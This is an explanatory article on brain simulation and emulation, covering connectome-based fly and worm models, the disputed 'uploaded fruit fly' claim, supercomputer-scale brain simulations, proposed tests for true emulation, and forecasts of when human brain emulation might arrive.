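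Serre distinguishes a simulation from an emulation. If Stanford's model works, it could be a very good simulation of brain activity at the scale of millimetres, and doctors might use it to choose where to stimulate a diseased brain. Its training data would not record individual synapses, so it could not supply the wiring that an emulation needs. It is also unlikely to recover a participant's private memories, unless they affected the person's scans or behaviour during those 140 hours.

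## Computer simulations of brains and how they are tested

To turn a wiring map into a working model, researchers must give each neuron a rule for when to fire and each synapse a strength. Standard maps contain neither, so every brain simulation so far combines measurements with guesses.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The simplest widely used rule for a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a type of point neuron. Input raises the voltage across the cell's membrane, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold first. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in a fruit fly's brain the same two equations:

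dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt), V is its resting voltage of −52 mV, and g is the input from its synapses. T (20 milliseconds) sets how slowly the voltage leaks away, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how slowly the input fades. When another neuron sends it a spike, g changes by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if inhibitory. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV. The voltage then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

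Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 200 excitatory synapses, so that g jumps to 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. A computer can calculate what follows in steps of 1 millisecond, although real simulations use finer ones. In the first step, the voltage rises by 55/20 = 2.75 mV and g falls by a fifth, to 44 mV. In the second, the voltage rises by another (44 − 2.75)/20 = 2.06 mV.

| Milliseconds after the spike arrives | Push from synapses, g (mV) | Voltage, v (mV) |
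|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.00 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.25 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.19 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.67 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.58, so the neuron fires |

With 100 synapses instead of 200, the voltage would peak more than 2 mV short of the threshold and then leak away. Solving the equations exactly shows that a single spike must arrive through at least 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Few connections in a fly's brain are that strong, so a model neuron usually fires only when several inputs arrive close together.

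### Running the fly's brain

Shiu and colleagues applied these equations to 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. They took the number of synapses and the inferred type of transmitter from the map, and the electrical properties from earlier studies of flies. They adjusted only one value, the 0.275 mV per synapse. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

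Shiu and colleagues then activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model at various rates. At 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 a second, 455 did. In one test, MN9 became active in all 100 runs with the real wiring, but in only one run in 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. This is good evidence that the result depended on the fly's wiring, since the equations and the overall mix of strengths were the same in both cases.

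The best test was a set of experiments on living flies. The researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly extended its feeding tube. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95 percent. However, only 14 types made the fly extend its feeding tube, so guessing "no" every time would have been right for 87 percent of them all.

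The model also predicted that activating a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would reduce the firing of MN9, though not enough to silence it when the sugar signal was strong. This contradicted earlier research suggesting that these neurons attracted flies to weak salt. Tests on real flies matched the model's prediction. When the researchers switched on the Ir94e neurons, fewer flies reached for a weak sugar solution, but they still reached for a strong one.

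The model gave similar results for grooming. It identified the neurons already known to make a fly clean its antennae, starting from the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely excite a key cell in this circuit, despite having 78 synapses onto it, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 percent agreed with experiment. Without the 106 light experiments, the figure was 84 percent. Some errors arose because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect in the model, but inhibiting the same neuron in a real fly may release other neurons from its control. The model also has no neuropeptides, and its prediction failed for a cell type called Usnea that seems to need them. The results also depended on a guess about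 glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When the researchers assumed that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

### Training a model of the fly's vision

Another way to fill in missing values is to train a model on a task that the real circuit performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 unknown values, because they assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties. They adjusted these values with the methods used to train artificial neural networks until the model could judge how things were moving in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

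The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experiments had already shown whether the cell prefers light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction across the ten versions was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The versions also identified the cells known to detect motion. A model with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns still did well on brightness but badly on the direction of motion, so the wiring alone was not enough to predict how cells respond to direction.

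Training did not fully determine how each cell behaved either. One cell type, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 trained versions of the model, it preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.30 for the correct group and 5.32 and 5.36 for the other two. All of them had the same wiring and could detect motion, and most people judging them by their performance would not have noticed that some worked the wrong way. Lappalainen and colleagues could tell them apart only because other researchers had recorded from the real cells.

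Neither fly model copies a particular fly's mind. The visual model repeats a standard wiring pattern, assembled from partial maps, across the eye. Shiu's model uses one fly's wiring, but it gives every neuron the same electrical properties and keeps the synapses fixed.

### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Researchers published the roundworm's connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986, but no one has yet built a complete digital worm, which suggests that wiring is not the main obstacle. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been trying to build one since 2011. Its 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes joining a neural model called c302 to Sibernetic, a physical model of the worm's body in fluid or gel. The combined model can crawl in a basic way, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in this version pass only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons get no feedback about the worm's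 movements. Scientists have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project had to estimate others from related channels in other species.

In BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, simulated neurons control 96 muscles, the body moves through simulated fluid, and the change in surroundings feeds back to the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. Its neurons are far more detailed than Shiu's, with branching shapes and 14 kinds of ion channel. But the team could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings of single cells, and it adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

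BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons. It performs one behaviour, while real worms also learn, sleep and search for mates. Like all the other worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, it lacks neuropeptides, which carry signals outside the worm's wiring. For these reasons, researchers consider it a promising simulation but not an emulation.

### The "uploaded" fruit fly

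In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking about, cleaning itself and eating banana beside a flickering image of a brain. The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Millions of people saw the claim. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post two days later, explains what the company had done. It had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physical model of a fly's body with 87 joints, in a loop of four steps:

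1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or imaginary dust landing on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates the response of its neurons over 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as walking forward, turning or grooming.
4. The body model carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

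Eon Systems' staff picked the output neurons by hand. Two pairs of cells, DNa01 and DNa02, controlled steering, and oDN1 controlled forward speed. A few others started grooming, and MN9 started feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body, and they work in groups. The staff also chose how strongly each selected neuron should affect the body, and the company acknowledges that some of these choices were arbitrary.

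Controllers in the body model, not the brain model, generated the leg movements. Programmers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord does this work, but the female fly map that Eon used does not include the cord. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, puts the number of missing neurons there at about 15,000. The brain activity in the video was also misleading, because much of it came from Lappalainen's visual model. The company described those signals as "somewhat decorative", with little influence on what the fly did.

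The critique argues that the video would have looked much the same if the brain model had been replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body programmed to balance and walk can hide a brain model's mistakes, because it turns even a badly timed signal into a coordinated step.

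The connectome probably did help determine when the fly ate, because Shiu's shuffling test suggests that sugar would rarely have activated MN9 in a randomly wired brain. But the movement, which was the most impressive part of the video, depended least on the connectome.

The 91 percent figure almost certainly comes from Shiu's 2024 study, in which 91 percent of 164 predictions agreed with experiment. Most of those predictions were about whether activating a certain type of neuron would make a fly extend its feeding tube. The model had no body, and nobody had found a 91 percent match between the virtual fly's behaviour and a real fly's. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, a repost of Eon's announcement, gives the earlier model's accuracy as 95 percent, which matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the light experiments.

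Andregg had mentioned some limitations in the original announcement, including that the fly could not form long-term memories. When critics objected to the word "upload", Andregg told The Verge that uploading was not a "binary concept" and had different levels. This is a reasonable view of brain models in general, and Zanichelli and colleagues also grade them on several scales, such as wiring accuracy and the ability to learn. But if any model with some real wiring is a partial upload, then Shiu's and Lappalainen's models were partial uploads two years earlier. Eon's fly also falls short of the minimal standard for an emulation, which requires a variety of cell types. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

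Philip Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, was more cautious than Andregg. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and made the fly walk.

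The fly's body had 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and trunk. The researchers assigned these signals at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might receive the angle of a knee. They left the worm's wiring as it was. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 motors in the fly's legs, and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies.

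After training, the virtual fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total, so the result is not evidence of how either animal moves. Brunton's team concluded that the trained network had done all the learning and that the worm's brain had only supplied a rich enough mixture of signals.

The three reviewers for the journal *eLife* liked the demonstration but found gaps in it. The team had asserted that a randomly connected network would work as well as the worm's. One reviewer said they should have tested this by shuffling the connectome or replacing it with something simpler. Without that control, nobody knows how much the worm's wiring contributed. The other two pointed out that worms crawl by producing rhythms and that walking is rhythmic too, so the trained network might have picked up a real rhythm from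 the worm's circuits. The model would then be a poor copy of a fly but not quite meaningless. One of them also asked how the team could have recognised the model as meaningless if they had not built it to be.

The sphinx differs from Eon's system in that Brunton's team trained a new network to connect brain and legs, whereas Eon used existing walking controllers and set many of the links by hand. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can behave like an animal without containing anything like that animal's brain. An earlier virtual fly, described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, had already suggested this. It walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. Srinivas Turaga, who leads the group that built it, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to Eon's body model in the same way might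 produce a walking fly.

The same problem came up in September 2026, when researchers released the male fly's connectome, which includes the nerve cord. Within days, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that engineers had used it to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not connect sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The creator of a fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks to music, said it had learned one song and could not play others. Other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as Brunton's team had, or changed the strengths of its connections. Participants said in Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) that their flies ran on real wiring plus human-written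 rules and were not uploads.

### Simulations as large as a human brain

Much larger simulations exist, but they rely on less data about individual neurons. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons, with branches divided into many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The team based the neurons on real cells and the long-range connections on maps of how regions of the mouse brain are linked. It had no connectome to copy, so it generated the individual synapses from statistics, as the Blue Brain Project had done for a piece of rat cortex.

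In 2024, Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics processors. It had about 560 synapses per neuron, roughly half the usual estimate for people. The group used MRI scans of a person's brain to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to link the regions, then connected individual neurons at random within those limits. It adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the person's scans. The match was close, but it is weak evidence that the simulated neurons behave like real ones, because the group had fitted the model to that kind of signal.

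In late 2025, Markus Diesmann's group at Germany's Jülich Research Centre showed that its software could scale up to JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. The whole machine could hold about 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion connections, comparable to the human cortex. The group was testing software and hardware, and did not claim to have copied any person's brain.

| Model | Mostly measured | Inferred, fitted or assumed |
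|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, 2024 | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Transmitters; identical electrical properties; strength per synapse; no activity at rest |
| Fly motion vision, 2024 | Typical wiring between 64 cell types | 734 values for neurons and synapses, set by training |
| Worm (BAAIWorm), 2024 | Wiring; shapes of neurons; electrical behaviour of five neurons | Electrical behaviour of the other neurons; strength and sign of synapses |
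| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Examples of cell types; links between regions | Nearly every individual connection |
| Human-sized brain, Fudan, 2024 | Size of regions and links between them, from MRI | Every individual neuron and connection |

These runs do show that computing power is no longer the main problem, at least for simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The higher figures are for a neuron modelled as five compartments. If human neurons needed the same, simulating a human brain would take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. That is 3 to 34 times Kurzweil's estimate for matching the brain's abilities, but well below the 10¹⁹ he allowed for an upload. Fugaku can already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

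Memory is a harder problem, because a simulation of the human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, and one of the best graphics processors of 2025 holds 288. Engineers would have to spread the model over roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors, and passing spikes between them would slow the simulation down. Simulating neurons in more detail would raise all of these figures. Even with a faster computer, researchers would still not know what values to put in the table's right-hand column.

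### Tests for a real emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have no standard way to judge an emulation. But their own proposals overlap a good deal with those of Eon's critics, and together they suggest five kinds of test.

The first test is whether the model can predict neural activity that its builders did not use to make it. For example, they might fit the model to the first half of a recording and compare its predictions with the second half. One group has done this with artificial neural networks and recordings from 284 worms, and its best networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks did not contain the worm's wiring, so predicting activity well is not enough to show that a model works as the brain does. An emulation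 should also reproduce activity when the animal is doing nothing in particular. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking for known internal patterns, such as the ring of neurons that a fly uses as a compass.

Interventions are a stricter test because they reveal causes. Researchers can silence or activate a neuron in both the animal and the model, then see whether the effects match. This is why Shiu's experiments with light are more convincing than Eon's video. For worms, the Princeton group has already measured how signals pass between neurons, so models can be checked against those measurements. Human brains would be much harder to test this way.

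The model should also work in situations its builders did not prepare it for. Eon's fly lived in a world so simple that it usually had only one sensible thing to do. A better test would offer a choice between food and safety, or change the animal's state. A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, and Shiu's model cannot reproduce the difference because it does not represent hunger. Repeating each test with a shuffled connectome would show whether the wiring mattered.

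Current whole-brain models do worst at learning. Flies can learn to avoid a smell that has been paired with a shock, and the memory fades over time. An emulated fly should learn and forget at about the same speeds as a real fly, without outside retraining.

A copy of a particular individual should also have that individual's memories. Researchers could train one fly to avoid a smell, leave another untrained, scan both, and have someone who did not know which was which test the two copies. Only the copy of the trained fly should avoid the smell. A copy of a person would have to be asked about things that someone else could confirm but that no diary or message recorded, because a language model with access to such records might also pass.

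## Extrapolated trends and the record of past predictions

No model of any animal has yet passed all of these tests, so forecasts for the human brain depend on how fast the necessary technology is improving. Forecasters usually take a quantity that has grown at a steady rate for years, such as the computing power that $1,000 buys, and calculate when it will reach the level needed to copy a brain.

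### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his version of this method the law of accelerating returns. He accepts that any one technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it nears its limits. But engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, and success attracts more money, so he expects a new technology to take over before the old one stalls. He traced this through five kinds of computing machinery, from electromechanical calculators around 1900 to integrated circuits. The computing power available at a fixed price grew throughout, and its growth sped up.

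*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes Kurzweil as treating this history as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. The history does not prove that, because nothing guarantees that the next successor will arrive in time, even though one always has so far.

To get a date from the trend, one counts the doublings still needed and multiplies by the time each one takes:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(amount needed ÷ amount available now)

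In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times as much, the capacity of all human brains combined, around 2049. That increase requires about 33 doublings in 26 years, or one roughly every nine months. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the performance of graphics processors per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, 33 doublings would take about 82 years, which would move the date from 2049 to 2105.

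His 2045 date for the Singularity comes from a similar calculation. In *The Singularity Is Near* he assumed that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the machines bought in one year would perform 10³⁵ calculations a second. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations a second each, would perform 10²⁶, a billionth as many.

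The first of these milestones was due in 2023. A graphics card that cost about $1,200 that year did roughly 5 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit calculations a second, 400 times fewer than Kurzweil had predicted for $1,000. In the coarser 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, it fell short by a factor of about 50. If performance doubled every year, his forecast would be six to nine years too early. That is respectable for a forecast made 22 years ahead, but it concerns computers, and he has no comparable record of predictions about brains.

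### How much computing power a copy needs

Horgan's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second assumes a quadrillion synapses, each receiving ten spikes a second, and counts each spike's arrival as one calculation. Other methods give similar figures for matching what a brain can do. Joseph Carlsmith, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of estimate. One counts the calculations needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and another scales up from artificial systems that do the job of a known part of the brain, such as the retina. The other two are based on the brain's energy use and on how much information its cells can pass to one another. Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ calculations a second was more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software.

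A copy would need more computing power, because it has to do those tasks the way the brain does. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much a copy of a human brain would need at each level of detail. They then calculated when a computer that powerful would cost $1 million, using a slow trend based on ordinary computers and a faster one based on supercomputers.

| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Date, ordinary computers | Date, supercomputers |
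|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spikes in each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| The cell's small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

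The spiking level needs 100 times Horgan's figure because the model updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if modelling the electrical activity of the branches provides enough detail, full human emulations should be possible before mid-century. Their conclusion was about hardware, and they said that working out a model's settings from scans was the hardest and least understood problem.

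Their dates for the spiking level can now be checked. For a project with $1 billion to spend, they subtracted 19 years from the ordinary-computer dates and 11 from the supercomputer dates, which puts the spiking level at 2023 and 2008. The first machine on the public rankings to pass 10¹⁸ calculations a second was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in 2022. It cost about $600 million, so the ordinary-computer date was about a year late and the supercomputer date was 14 years early. On the ordinary-computer trend, $1 billion would buy enough computing for the branch level in 2049.

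LineShine, in Shenzhen, is now the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), it performs 2.198 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second on the standard benchmark, more than twice what the spiking level requires. But on a second benchmark, in which the processors spend much of their time waiting for data, it reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁶, or one percent of that speed. Brain simulations also move a lot of data. Fudan University's human-sized model, which used about 14,000 graphics processors, ran 120 times slower than a real brain. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) attributes this mainly to slow links between the processors.

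AI companies are building far larger collections of processors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that more than 60 giant sites, including some still under construction, have a combined capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 processors (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). One H100 does about 10¹� calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI, so all of them together would slightly exceed the 10²² figure for the branch level. Detailed neuron models usually need at least 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about 15 times more slowly, reducing the total to about 8 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by late 2028.

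Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. This is even faster than the growth Kurzweil assumed, but his law is about how much computing a fixed sum buys. Much of the growth in total capacity comes from companies buying more chips, which cannot continue at this pace for decades. Still, if someone had the data for a branch-level model of a human brain, they would probably have a machine to run it before mid-century.

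Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, objects to this way of measuring progress. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), he compares brain science to astronomy. Rockets improved quickly, but astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so travellers ended up further from their goal. He argues that while futurists count how many transistors equal a brain's worth of neurons, neuroscientists keep discovering that each neuron does more than a transistor could.

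This argument is now weak as a claim about machine intelligence, because networks of very simple artificial neurons do many things that Loeb expected to require more lifelike ones. It is stronger as an argument about copying the brain. The table gives some idea of how much each discovery would raise the requirement and delay the dates. If proteins turned out to matter, the requirement would be 10,000 times higher than at the branch level, and the dates would be 15 to 25 years later. But a copy may not need every new detail that neuroscientists find in neurons, and Loeb gives no reason to think that most of them matter.

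### A probability distribution for the arrival date

Sandberg later replaced the roadmap's single dates with a range. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that an emulation requires a powerful enough computer that the project can afford, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. He had a computer generate 100,000 possible futures by drawing each unknown at random:

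1. It picked a level of detail, usually close to the branch level, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
2. It fitted a curve to a random sample of past data on computing power per dollar and found when the budget would buy enough. The curve had to level off eventually, to allow for physical limits.
3. It picked a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to start, and gave that work about ten years, with a wide margin.
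4. It picked a date for the neuroscience in the same way, with a margin three times as wide.
5. It took the latest of the three dates as the year of the first emulation.

In the futures where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Of those dates, 2.4 percent fell before 2040, a quarter before 2053, and three quarters before 2080. In the other 20 percent of futures, computers never became powerful enough. Including those futures lowers the chance of an emulation by 2053 from 25 percent to about 20 percent.

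The result depends heavily on the computing data. With an older dataset, the median fell to 2059, but computers were inadequate in 51 percent of futures. When Sandberg removed the levelling-off and fitted a plain exponential curve, the median rose to 2115, because that curve followed the slow growth of the whole twentieth century and missed the faster growth after 2000.

Sandberg acknowledges that the model's other inputs were guesses and advises readers to treat its predictions very skeptically. He assumed that someone would eventually work out how to interpret a scan, because he had no way to estimate the chance that nobody would. He set a budget for the computer but not for the scan, so his typical date for successful scanning, around 2040, does not take its cost into account.

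Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the successful futures, and neuroscience was last in 35 percent. The boom in AI hardware has probably changed this balance. A data centre like the one planned in New Mexico costs far more than the $1 billion Sandberg allowed, and companies are building many of them. If enough computing power were available sooner, the arrival date would depend mostly on scanning and neuroscience, where the model had the least data.

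### Trends in recording and mapping

Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse. Reaching the 86 billion in a human brain would take about 16.4 more doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously with electrodes had doubled every 7.4 years since the 1950s. If that pace continued from 2025, recordings would cover a whole human brain in the 2140s.

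Progress since then has been faster, especially in optical recording. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging has gone from a few thousand neurons in 2008 to about a million, which works out to one doubling every two years. At that rate, it would cover every neuron in a human brain by 2058. But calcium imaging gained much of its coverage by measuring each neuron less often. When they account for both the number of neurons and the sampling rate, the improvement since 2008 is about 100-fold, or one doubling every 2.6 years. A complete human recording would need 200 measurements of every neuron each second, or about 17 trillion measurements per second, compared with 2 million for the largest mouse recording. Closing that gap would take 23 doublings, which at 2.6 years each would take until about 2085.

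The cost of mapping a brain's wiring fell from $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm map published in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. That is a halving every 5.3 years, and at this rate the cost would reach $1 around 2060. A chart in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues shows it reaching about $1 as early as 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months. A map of the human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1. Governments have paid for projects larger than the $86 billion map, since Schons gives the cost of the Apollo programme as about $300 billion in today's money.

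| Goal | Starting point in 2025 | Doubling or halving time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every human neuron at once | 1 million neurons | 7.4 years | 2146 |
| Record every human neuron at once | 1 million neurons | 2 years | 2058 |
| Record every human neuron 200 times a second | 2 million measurements a second | 2.6 years | 2085 |
| Map neurons for $1 each | $100, small animals | 5.3 years | 2060 |
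| Map neurons for $1 each | $1,000, mice | 5.3 years | 2078 |

Emulation might be possible before the dates forecast for complete recording, because its builders might be able to extrapolate from partial recordings. But complete recording itself may come later than even the latest of those dates, because of the physical limits on recording inside a living brain. Schons thinks a whole mouse brain may not be recorded until late this century, if ever.

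The mapping trend is based on only two animals, neither of them a mammal. Schons puts the current price for mice above $1,000 a neuron. Starting from $1,000 adds 18 years to the projection, and human neurons would probably cost more still. But the halving time is an average over four decades, and for much of that period hardly anybody was mapping whole brains. Most of the fall in price came when software took over the tracing from people with coloured pens. The price may therefore have fallen faster in recent years than the average rate, and it could reach $1 a neuron well before 2060.

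### Kurzweil and Vinge

Kurzweil's forecasts for brain science have done worse than his forecasts for computing. In 2005 he expected researchers to understand all the brain's regions in detail within two decades, but they do not yet understand any region of the human brain that well. He also expected brain scanning to keep improving exponentially. The best methods for scanning dead tissue have improved enormously, but more than 20 years later, the functional MRI scanner in Stanford's new project still measures living brains at a scale of millimetres.

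Kurzweil was closer with his prediction of effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Schons says large language models now surpass people at many cognitive tasks, and that their workings have little in common with those of brain tissue. So something like the predicted result arrived roughly on time, but without engineers first learning the brain's methods, as Kurzweil had said they would. This is good evidence that his computing trends can help predict machine intelligence, but it also shows that success with machine intelligence does not mean brain science is on schedule.

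The best known predicted date after Kurzweil's comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who popularised the idea of the Singularity. In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The end of that range is about four years away. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might emerge from computers, networks of computers and their users, close links between people and machines, or biologically improved human brains. None of these requires copying a human brain, so his forecast could come true without any progress towards uploading.

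### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the most specific promise about copying a brain and had the most funding to pursue it. He started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) described the project's computer as four refrigerator-sized boxes in a basement that could together perform 22.8 trillion operations a second. Horgan's figure for the brain is about 440 times higher, and Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons is about 44,000 times higher.

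In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said the mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. One of his reasons was that two billion people suffered from mental disorders and doctors had found most of their drugs by trial and error. He said his team could build the brain within ten years and that, if it succeeded, a hologram would come back to address the TED audience. The deadline passed in 2019 without a model of a human brain.

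By then the plan had grown into the much larger Human Brain Project, which the European Commission launched in 2013 as a ten-year programme of about €1 billion, with Markram among its directors. The budget eventually came to €607 million. The project's most prominent aim was to simulate the human brain, but it was also supposed to build shared computing tools and bring together Europe's neuroscientists.

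The Human Brain Project soon divided neuroscientists. In an open letter published on 7 July 2014, hundreds of them said the project was "not on course" and asked the European Commission to examine its science and management before renewing it. They objected to its emphasis on simulation and data-sharing technology over research into thought and behaviour, according to The Scientist's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project*. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, said it was crazy to think anyone knew enough about the brain to know what to simulate. Markram called the opposition premature. Project officials met some of the signatories three days after the letter, as Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Addresses Detractors*, but the dispute continued.

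The project removed Markram from its leadership in 2015 and turned partly towards the more modest goal of building tools for sharing and analysing brain data. Mineault (2026) argues in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* that the warning signs were visible from the start. More than 100 institutions needed one leader with a clear and achievable plan, and Markram had promised too much. Mineault's more important criticism is that the project was almost entirely computational. Many of the details Markram wanted in the simulation were unknown, the tools to measure them did not exist, and the project never intended to measure them itself.

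Markram's team did publish a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex in 2015, and later one of 4.2 million neurons. By Schons's figures for rodents, the larger simulation covers about 2 percent of a rat's brain, and it has about 0.005 percent as many neurons as a human brain. A reviewer in the journal *eLife*, quoted by Mineault, called the results of one recent paper on the simulation "solid" but added that a much smaller portion of it would probably have given the same results. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

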